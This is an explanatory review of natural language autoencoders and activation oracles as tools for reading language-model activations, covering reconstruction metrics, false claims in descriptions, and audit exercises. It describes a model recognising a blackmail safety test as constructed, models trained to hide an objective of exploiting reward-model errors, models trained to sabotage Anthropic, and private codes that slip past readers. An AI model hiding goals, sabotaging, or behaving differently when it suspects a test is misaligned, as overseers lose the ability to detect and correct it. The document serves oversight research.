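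Unmodified copies of the model do not work, because a verbalizer writes nonsense if it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both the verbalizer and the reconstructor some initial training, called a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and record the last activation of each. Claude Opus 4.5 then describes the features of each text that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

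In the main phase, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and earns a reward based on

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

A description scores higher the closer its reconstruction is to the original, and reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring descriptions more likely. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression to reduce the same squared error on the descriptions it receives. A further penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. Without a warm start, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

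The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many activations. If always guessing h̄ gives a mean squared error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raises this to 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes more steps than the last.

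FVE compares activations, so it does not measure whether a description is true or useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor on only the last twelve tokens of the original text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, so an NLA can easily raise its score by copying the text. One of their NLAs, which received activations from twelve positions at once, reached about 0.8 and quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard design.

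### Testing the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scored NLA descriptions on five tasks with known answers. One task uses activations from a transcript of about 30 multiple-choice questions, in which a black square either always marks the correct answer or always marks a wrong one. A judge reads the NLA's description and decides which kind of transcript it was. Other tasks involve classifying texts and identifying a user's traits, such as occupation.

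Scores on all five tasks rose during training for three Claude models, although some gains were small. On classification, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. This NLA did best on four of the five tasks despite having the lowest FVE, so FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results show that the descriptions carry information, but not that an overseer needs an NLA to get it.

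Bazzani and Mossing chose facts that the model under study could not easily report. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B to identify an author's native language or age group, or a book's period, giving it either the text or NLA descriptions of its own activations. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings. This is stronger evidence that an NLA can add something. But the verbalizer is a trained copy of Qwen, so it may have done some of the deduction.

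Bazzani and Mossing also found that more training can make descriptions less useful. Every score improved in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the technique behind a maths answer. They suggest that descriptions gradually lose details that help an auditor but not the reconstructor.

Neither longer training nor a better design helped on one task. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions wrongly after seeing a misleading hint, and a judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the hint had caused the mistake. The researchers could check the judge's decision because they had also asked Qwen each question without the hint. The text shows whether a square marks the right answer, but whether the hint changed Qwen's answer depends on what Qwen would have answered without it. A single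 activation may contain little information about that.

The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which word order or odd phrasing carries information that readers wouldn't notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by changing descriptions' form but not their meaning. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French reduced FVE only slightly, and the losses did not grow with training. Summaries of two or three sentences reduced it a lot, but they also left out information. These tests make a code based on wording or order unlikely. They don't rule out a code based on which facts a description mentions, because it would survive a paraphrase, and NLA descriptions do include false details.

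### Evaluation awareness

Developers especially want to know whether a model recognizes a safety test as a test, because it might behave better during a test than in normal use. In one such test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer called Kyle planned to replace it and was having an affair. It chose not to blackmail Kyle, and it did not write in its reasoning that it suspected a test. But NLA descriptions of the same run included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

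Nobody can observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make the belief more or less likely and checked whether the NLA's output moved in the same direction. For each transcript, they took the NLA's descriptions at 50 random positions in the model's responses. A language model judged each description, and a transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one description mentioned a test. The language model's judgements agreed with those of two authors on 97% of 186 descriptions.

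The researchers first compared evaluations with ordinary use. Among 50 internal coding transcripts, the method flagged two, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated 5% as an approximate noise level and found awareness above that level on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. The noise level is uncertain, because two flags in 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

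Next, they derived a vector by comparing a prompt about being under test with a similar neutral prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this vector to the model's activations raised NLA-measured awareness, and subtracting it lowered awareness. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For instance, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although some of the differences were within the noise.

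The researchers call this a relative measure because it can compare two tests or conditions but does not measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested, so a result of 20% does not mean that the model thinks a test is 20% likely. The result also depends on how many positions they read. If each description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test, reading ten descriptions per transcript would flag 10% of transcripts, and reading fifty would flag 39%. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote about being tested, apparently because 50 positions rarely included the relevant part of a long response.

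Šekrst and Geld object that the three experiments do not show what the model represents. A state that encodes artificial-looking prompts or exam formatting would respond to realistic rewrites in the same way as a belief about being tested. The steering experiment avoids this problem because the evaluation prompts stay the same. But if researchers add a pattern for "test" and the NLA's description then mentions a test, the description may only reflect the pattern they added. The results support using the measure to compare versions of an evaluation, where artificial formatting is worth finding anyway, but they give weaker support to claims about what the model believed in one transcript.

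### Prompted and unprompted text

A tool that answers questions can guess from the wording of the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered an English message in Russian. NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the model switched languages. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" might have said yes because the question suggested it. The NLA had no such cue because it wasn't asked a question. Across five transcripts with different language switches, its descriptions rarely mentioned any foreign language other than the one the model switched to.

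As a made-up example, suppose an oracle answers yes in 80% of cases where the model represents the user as Russian and in 20% of other cases. A yes then multiplies the odds that the representation is present by 4, and a no divides them by 4. Suppose an NLA description mentions Russian in only 20% of the cases where the representation is present, but in 0.2% of the others. A mention then multiplies the odds by 100, while an omission lowers them by only about a fifth. Unprompted text is therefore better than a question for finding a problem but worse for ruling one out.

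Ruling something out also requires a question that the oracle can answer reliably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained verbalizers to answer questions and found that simple rewordings shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested an oracle on 16 runs of another model, using activations from text that already included the model's recommendation. The oracle got 2 right when the question was "What answer is this model going to give?" and 7 right, from the same activations, when it was "What is the model recommending?" A question that listed the possible answers worked better still. The sample is small, but these differences show why a tester should try each wording on a case with a known answer before trusting a negative result.

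Invented answers are also harder to recognize when they respond to an auditor's question, because they can sound relevant even when nothing in the activation supports them. When asked about a reply to a request for ways to bypass an electronic lock, one oracle gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names.

Developers could ask the model itself whether a transcript came from a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA. A follow-up question lets the model combine clues it had not put together while responding, and developers would have to rely on the model to answer honestly. The researchers expect a verbalizer to be less affected by both problems because it gets only one activation and is rewarded for reconstruction. The argument is reasonable, but these experiments did not test it on a model that was trying to deceive.

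### The cost of reading activations

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Reading every position of a 10,000-token transcript would therefore produce about 5 million tokens of description, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens. Probes and SAEs use little enough compute to run on far more text. Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took 16 H100 processors a day and a half, or about 580 processor-hours.

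Averaging neighbouring activations and describing them together reduces the number of descriptions needed. The right amount of averaging depends on the target, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't know how much to use. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging over more positions made an NLA worse at revealing a Taboo model's secret word, which shows up mostly at the start of the model's reply. More averaging helped when Qwen had made up a fact because a tool was broken, since signs of this appeared throughout the made-up passage.

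Reusing an NLA on modified versions of a model also saves money. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions from NLAs trained on the original models included the secret word of Taboo versions at 14% to 27% of positions. At the 14% rate, reading ten positions would reveal the word 78% of the time if positions were independent. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead used the NLA to describe the difference between the modified and original models' activations, which revealed the word for most of the Taboo models. Taboo versions differ from the originals in one narrow way, so reuse may work less well after extensive retraining.

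### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that NLA training rewards a description for helping a reconstructor reproduce an activation, which the description can do without explaining what the activation does. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words that set off the state and also claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the list is enough to identify the activation, the claim adds nothing to the score, and a false claim would lower the score only if it moved the reconstruction away from the target.

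They compare this with an experiment in which a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The result supports the claim that the model had used Texas as a step towards the answer. An NLA could describe the same state as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". If both phrases led to equally good reconstructions, training would not favour the first, even though only the first helps explain the answer.

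NLAs allow a similar experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation halfway through a rhyming couplet and changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and other words to match. They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the instructions offered a reward for even ones. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made the model more likely to give an odd number.

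Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show a causal connection. But the added vector may work like an extra instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. If so, the experiment would not show that the original state was a belief about rewards. The method also has technical limits. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the "mouse" description, instead of adding the difference, did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same kind of replacement consistently changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

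Each such experiment tests only the words that the researchers change, and can test them only if they predict something observable. For example, a person can check "plans to rhyme with rabbit" by reading the next line. Šekrst and Geld note that for claims about hidden goals, the only ground truth available is a goal that researchers have planted.

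## Claim-by-claim checks of those descriptions

Most tests of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) give each description a single score, such as how well it reconstructs the activation or whether a judge can answer a question using it. A description can get a good score even if most of its sentences are false. To find out how often this happens, researchers split descriptions into separate claims and check each one.

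### How many claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, such as an article about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out the claims in the NLA's descriptions that the text could confirm or refute, sorted them by how specific they were, and judged each one. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims that name a person, work or other entity and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. If each claim's truth were independent of the others, a description with one theme, two entities and two details would be entirely true only 0.3% of the time.

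Most of the false claims were on topic. For the Korean article, one description cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real royal chronicle that the article never mentioned. A reader who knows the subject will find this kind of error plausible.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. However, neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same verbalizer describes them all, so ten repetitions of a claim are much weaker evidence than ten independent reports.

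A false claim shouldn't help the reconstructor recover the activation, so the researchers deleted one claim at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting an on-topic false claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. But the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

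All of these error rates are for claims about the text, not for claims about what the model was planning or suspected.

### False descriptions that reconstruct well

NLA training begins with descriptions written by another model, and Zhang and Turner tested how much those descriptions matter. They trained several NLAs for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, varying the descriptions Claude wrote for the warm start. In one run, every description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Training removed the sentence within 100 steps, probably because descriptions have a length limit and a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information.

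In another run, they told Claude to make every statement false. The resulting NLA explained 68% of the variance in the activations, almost as much as a normally trained NLA (70%). But only 0.7% of its claims fitted the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA, whose figure had fallen during training from 21% after the warm start.

Zhang and Turner suggest that a few true words may be enough for a good reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to lie, and an NLA whose starting descriptions covered only the end of the text explained 67% of the variance. The false claims might also follow a pattern that the reconstructor learns to decode. The two NLAs had similar reconstruction scores, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other.

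### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much reconstruction depends on each specific claim. The audit used an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B. It scores a description z by the cosine similarity between the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

r(z) = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

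The floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and unrelated activations, so a score of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then changes one claim to a false alternative and leaves the rest alone. The claim counts as grounded if the score falls by more than a threshold τ:

r(z) − r(z with claim c flipped) > τ

Flipping a claim isolates a specific fact better than deleting the claim would. If the editor replaces one Korean king's name with another's, the reconstructor still receives the information that the text is about a Korean king, so any fall in the score must come from the change of name.

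The descriptions had an average score of 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims, 4.2% were grounded at τ = 0.02, 2.1% at τ = 0.05 and 1.6% at τ = 0.10. At τ = 0.05, reconstruction detectably depended on only about 32 claims.

The first editing model Dingeto tried often rewrote neighbouring text as well, and only 68% of its edits were valid. These extra changes made about seven times as many claims appear grounded. The model used for the final audit made valid edits 99% of the time.

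The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test misses some information in the activation. In a control, Dingeto added candidate topics to descriptions and ranked them by reconstruction score. This recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%. Flipping a claim may also have little effect if another sentence conveys the same fact.

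Other measurements confirm that reconstruction relies mainly on the general subject. Paraphrasing the descriptions lowered the score only to 0.75, but masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. Linear probes that Dingeto trained on the same activations recovered the general subject 18% of the time and specific facts roughly 6% of the time, after correcting for chance. Many details may therefore be missing from the activation, or at least not stored in a form that a simple probe can read, and the verbalizer supplies plausible ones instead.

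Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward went up because the verbalizer learned to merge and rearrange sentences in ways that suited the metric, but a separate audit found no improvement. Choosing the description that another model rated most truthful out of five reduced the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%.

### Private codes

A claim can be grounded and still be false. To study this, Dingeto trained small language models on stories built from a template, so the correct value of every detail was known. In each story, a character's name, a place and an object come before the point where the NLA reads the activation, and an activity and an ending come after it. The table shows one description with a reconstruction score of 0.94.

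| Detail | Story | Description | Fall in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends on three false words and hardly on the one true word. The verbalizer and reconstructor can develop a private code, such as using "market" whenever the story is set in a forest. Even "paint" carries information, although the activity comes later in the story, so the activation cannot contain it. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs.

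The paraphrases and translations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to look for hidden codes would miss a code like this, because "market" stays "market" in a paraphrase and becomes "marché" in French. Dingeto found a better test, replacing the reconstructor with one that has never seen the verbalizer's descriptions. For the coded details, the share of claims that reconstruction depended on then fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. These results come from tiny models with a fixed vocabulary. The released Qwen NLA seems to have a different problem, because most of the details its descriptions get wrong are hard to find in the activation.

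### Making the model easier to check

Dingeto's proposed solution, called RECAP, changes the model under study instead of the NLA. During training, small linear classifiers read the model's activations and predict facts that the developer has chosen in advance. Their loss is added to the usual language-modelling loss with a weight w:

L = L_language + w · L_classifiers

This pushes the model to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. Dingeto tests the result with new, separately trained probes to check that the classifiers and the model haven't just adapted to each other.

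On the made-up stories, new probes could read all the chosen facts. NLAs trained for these models described the facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. Dingeto built a monitor that flags a claim if a probe is more than 90% confident of a different answer. For an ordinary model, 733 of 1,200 claims about the earlier part of the story were false, and the monitor caught only 27 of them because the probes were rarely confident enough. For the RECAP model, all 1,200 claims were true and the probes could confirm every one. But 706 of 800 claims about later events were false, and the probes could not check them because the activation did not contain the answers.

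Dingeto then used RECAP to further train Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The chosen facts were whether each of 64 words appeared in the previous 64 tokens. New probes detected the words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a control model. The language-modelling loss rose by 0.010, which could be due to chance.

The written descriptions improved less than the probes. A new NLA was correct on 44% of the words it mentioned, compared with 6% for the control. A probe set to find the same share of the words actually present was correct about 80% of the time. Larger reconstructors and direct rewards for truth did not close the gap, so some information was lost in turning the activation into text.

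When Dingeto fine-tuned the RECAP model without the classifiers, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps, but using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. The method also shows only what the model stores. Replacing the stored information barely changed the model's behaviour, so a fact that a probe can read may not affect what the model does.

### Descriptions edited to deceive

If developers used the reconstruction score as a test of truth, someone could edit a description to pass it. Dingeto simulated this by replacing a true word in a description with one that did not appear in the text. A randomly chosen false word lowered the score by 0.173, but the best-scoring false word lowered it by only 0.022, or 87% less.

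The table shows how well a probe on the activation could still distinguish true words from false ones.

| False word inserted | AUROC, RECAP model | AUROC, control model |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.993 | 0.729 |
| Closest in meaning to the true word | 0.971 | 0.635 |
| Best reconstruction score | 0.952 | 0.508 |
| Most likely to fool the probe | 0.909 | 0.242 |

The editor can't change the activation in either model, but that alone doesn't protect the control. The control's probe mistakes some absent words for present ones, and an editor that chooses its lie by the probe's score tends to pick those words. With RECAP, the probe makes few such errors for the editor to exploit.

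The protection covers only the 64 chosen words. For words outside the list, the probe did no better on the RECAP model than on the control. Its AUROC against the best-scoring lies was 0.546 on the RECAP model and 0.585 on the control. Like a structured form, RECAP therefore requires developers to decide in advance what they will need to check. The tests used a small model, mostly with single training runs, and did not cover attacks that change the activations themselves.

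### A reward for more than one best guess

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures usefulness and truth separately. One judge sees only the description and answers questions about the source text, such as which of ten passages comes next. A second compares each claim with the source text, and a third counts writing defects such as contradictions and repetition. Predictions about future text and claims about hidden computation don't count as true or false.

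In one example, the source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicates that the text discusses a real name, but it gives three wrong ones. It could help a judge identify the right passage while misleading anyone who wanted to know the name.

With descriptions from the four NLAs that Anthropic had released, the judge picked the right continuation 97% to 99% of the time, but 76% to 93% of the claims in those descriptions were unsupported by the source text. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three models, the unsupported share rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant share of false claims for Claude, so the trend may depend on the model or on how judges count such claims.

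Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to a blind spot in the training reward. The reconstructor has to commit to one guess, and activations are scaled to length 1. The lowest expected squared error for a description z is therefore

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The average is zero, so the expected error is 2. A description that narrows the options to left or right is informative, but the average is still zero and the error is still 2, so the verbalizer earns nothing for it.

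Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description together with a noisy copy of the activation and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies somewhere between "right" and "up", knowing that the answer is horizontal settles the question. The verbalizer's reward is the negative of the error summed over many noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

Here ε is the noise, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, and λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, which runs from −8 to 8.

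| Model and NLA | Questions about the text answered correctly | Right continuation chosen | Unsupported claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 79.7% | 97.6% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 96.6% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, standard | 84.2% | 96.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 96.2% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-8B, standard | 77.5% | 96.0% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
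| Apertus-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA cut unsupported claims by 9 to 17 percentage points with little change in usefulness, but most claims were still unsupported. The mathematics doesn't explain the improvement. It shows that the new reward can detect more kinds of information, but a description could earn that reward by conveying the information in a private code instead of true sentences. The same model acted as all three judges, so its errors could affect every column.

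### Vague and invented answers from oracles

Bauer and colleagues used chain-of-thought questions to discourage text inversion. These questions also made oracles' answers more specific, which at first increased the number of hallucinations that the judges counted. A specific claim such as "the model is about to recheck its division" is more likely to be wrong than "the model is solving a problem", so an error rate alone would favour the vaguer oracle. Conversely, Bazzani and Mossing found that training for factual accuracy made an NLA's descriptions vaguer.

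Further changes reduced hallucination without losing the gain in specificity. Bauer and colleagues fed activations from five neighbouring layers to the oracle, trained it on the studied model's own writing, and made the inserted activations stronger. The score for avoiding hallucination rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for specificity, on a scale where 0 is chance, rose from 0.076 with the original method to 0.205, which is still low. They also tried reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge, but the judge could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones, even with a rubric.

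Users can also filter an oracle's answers by asking the same question several times. In the game Taboo, an oracle gave the right word 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and accepted one only if at least eight agreed. Accepted answers were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases reached that level of agreement. In 100 cases, the filter would keep about 18 right answers and one wrong one, and discard about 28 that would have been right.

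Agreement between samples doesn't rule out an error they all share. Bai, in *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* (2026), describes an oracle asked to judge whether a conversation was a test. It cited the "structured format and specific layer mention" as evidence of a controlled environment. Those features probably came from the oracle's own prompt, which names a layer and contains placeholder symbols, so asking again would not remove them. Released oracles with broader training did not make this mistake.

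### Whether a description adds anything to the text

Even a true claim may tell an overseer nothing new. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if inspecting a model's internal state can reveal it but prompting the model cannot. They tested two older ways of turning activations into text. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations, much like an oracle, while Patchscopes inserts activations into a copy of the model that has had no further training.

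The benchmark asks for facts about something mentioned in the text, such as a country's currency. Llama-3.1-8B answered 64% of the questions correctly from the text alone. LIT and Patchscopes, which work from activations, scored 64% and 38%, so the activations gave no advantage. Llama was also tested on the output of a model trained to recover the original text from the activations. Its accuracy matched LIT's on most of the tasks, so recovering the original text could explain LIT's score.

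To test for privileged information, they taught a model made-up facts about invented people, as Karvonen and colleagues did for their oracles. They then gave the verbalizer activations from prompts that did not state those facts. Neither method got any answers right. In another version, the invented people had realistic names but randomly assigned attributes. The verbalizer gave the attribute that usually goes with such a name more often than the one the model had learned.

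Finally, the researchers reversed the roles by teaching the made-up facts only to the verbalizer. The verbalizer then gave the made-up answers 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and question, although the model under study had never learned them. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these may have been guesses, but none could have reflected what the model under study knew.

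Later tools do better. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles that correctly answered some questions about invented people. Bauer and colleagues found a case where activations helped more than text, when they asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. An oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last activation and 2.10 with the last fifty, which was better than Qwen3-8B did when it read the full text. Their benchmark also includes a cleaner test of whether an oracle's answers differ when the activations come from identical words in different contexts.

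Predictions about what a model will do next can also show whether a description contains something new. Bai collected NLA descriptions while Qwen2.5-7B read prompts asking for a story, and had a language model extract any predictions that did not just restate the prompt. The stories Qwen then wrote matched 60.8% of these predictions. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same predictions would fit a different story on the same subject. Many stories about lighthouse keepers, for example, include a storm. The descriptions also failed to answer over 95% of the questions Bai had prepared about the stories, so an overseer could not rely on them for a particular fact.

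### Training on answers that experiments can check

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by training a model to predict the results of interpretability experiments. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained explainer models to answer three kinds of question about Llama-3.1-8B: what kind of text activates a particular feature, how the output would change if an activation were replaced with one from a different prompt, and whether the answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed.

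For the last two kinds, the researchers got the correct answers by making the change and running the model again. The reference answers for feature descriptions are less reliable, because they come from an automatic labelling method that can be wrong. A judge rated the explainers' descriptions by how closely they matched those labels. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 when explaining its own features, compared with 70 for Qwen3-8B and 40 for an untrained copy of Llama.

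Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, scored only 64. This rose to 74 after the researchers trained a layer to convert the smaller model's activations into the larger model's format. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the model under study, did as well as the model itself. Having similar internal representations may therefore matter more for a good explainer than being the same model. This fits the poor results Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues got when they used one family of models to read another.

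The explainers' advantage was larger on full activations, which they had not seen in training. The score on these was 100 times the correlation between a direction's actual activity and the activity the description implied. Qwen3-8B scored 21 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 50, a correlation of 0.5 that still leaves much of the activity unexplained.

The question about hints is similar to asking whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, which Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs could not reveal. An explainer can also get this wrong, but anyone can check its answer by deleting the hint and running the model again. That check works because the question specifies the experiment to run, which an unprompted description of an activation does not do.

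## Audit exercises on models with planted flaws

To measure how useful a tool is, researchers train a model to have a known flaw, give auditors different tools, and count how often the auditors find the flaw with each one. Checking the accuracy of a tool's descriptions isn't enough, because an accurate description might not help an auditor, and one full of false details might still lead to the right conclusion.

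Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a 2025 exercise in which four teams investigated a model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three teams found its hidden objective, using SAEs, prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and analysis of the training data. People can take part only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later exercises mostly use language-model agents, like those in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which can start each run with no memory of earlier ones.

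Most exercises include only flawed models, so they can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones. This is weak evidence about false alarms, because an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The saboteurs also weren't trained to hide what they did.

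### Finding a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA helps an agent audit a model that hides its flaw. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included documents about a made-up University of Oxford paper. The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. To win, the auditor had to discover the root cause: the target had learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models.

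Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 to carry out the audits because it did not know about the original exercise. They varied which tools it could use and how much of the target's training data it could search.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable gain |
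| Early training data only, including the Oxford documents | No gain, because search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Higher win rate | No reliable gain |

In a typical successful audit without training data, the agent asked the target for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and ran the NLA on the reply. Some of the resulting descriptions referred to the behaviour as an example of "known reward model biases", most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

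The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias in general. An SAE learns features for concepts that appear often in its training text, and this one was trained on generic text that did not include the Oxford documents. A tool with a fixed dictionary of features can therefore have one for every symptom of a flaw but none for the cause. Earlier agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data, but such an SAE may be little more than a complicated way to search that data.

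The NLA's starting point is another explanation, besides the difference in format. The NLA also learned from generic text, but it began as a copy of the target, so its weights already held information from the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training brought out this knowledge. That is useful to an auditor who wants to know what the target has learned, but the descriptions may not reflect the particular activations the NLA was given. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help settle this. If it still mentioned reward-model bias, the idea would be coming from the NLA's own weights.

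Agents that could search only the early training data did better than those that could search all of it. The agents expected misalignment to come from later training, so they mostly looked there when they could. With only the early data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The NLA was nearly a distraction from searching the data. A document is much easier to check than a description of an activation, but searching for one works only if the training data discusses the flaw openly.

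The results also depended on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Developers auditing a new model would usually have no such research to guide their choice of layer. The NLA mainly helped agents connect an odd habit they had already noticed to its cause. It didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

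### Secret words and fine-tuned models

NLAs can reveal the secret words of Taboo models without retraining, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether text inversion could explain this. It compares positions where three such models read exactly the same text, so text inversion can't explain differences between them. At these positions, the NLA named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time.

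The same paper shows how to read less of each transcript. A simple classifier chose which positions to read based on the layout of the conversation, such as whether a token belonged to the user's message or to the markers before the reply. Success meant getting at least one description of the threat. On three of four datasets, reading 5% of positions achieved 95.8% of the success rate of reading all of them. The classifier had to learn from examples of the same kind of threat, so the method may save less reading when an auditor doesn't know what to expect.

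Blasi Núñez and colleagues used an NLA to describe the difference between two models' activations. They first used analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" to check whether NLAs can interpret arithmetic on activations. At the most informative position, the descriptions included the expected fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never contained the subtracted word. For the Taboo models, the most informative positions came before the user's message, so an auditor could look for changes without knowing what to ask or letting the model write anything.

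The method was less successful on models that had begun to misbehave more broadly after narrow training, for example on bad medical advice. It beat a method that uses only the models' outputs, but it did not beat the best existing methods for comparing models. Such changes in behavior are harder to recognize than a secret word, which stands out because it appears nowhere in the transcript.

### Tools that work alone but do not help an agent

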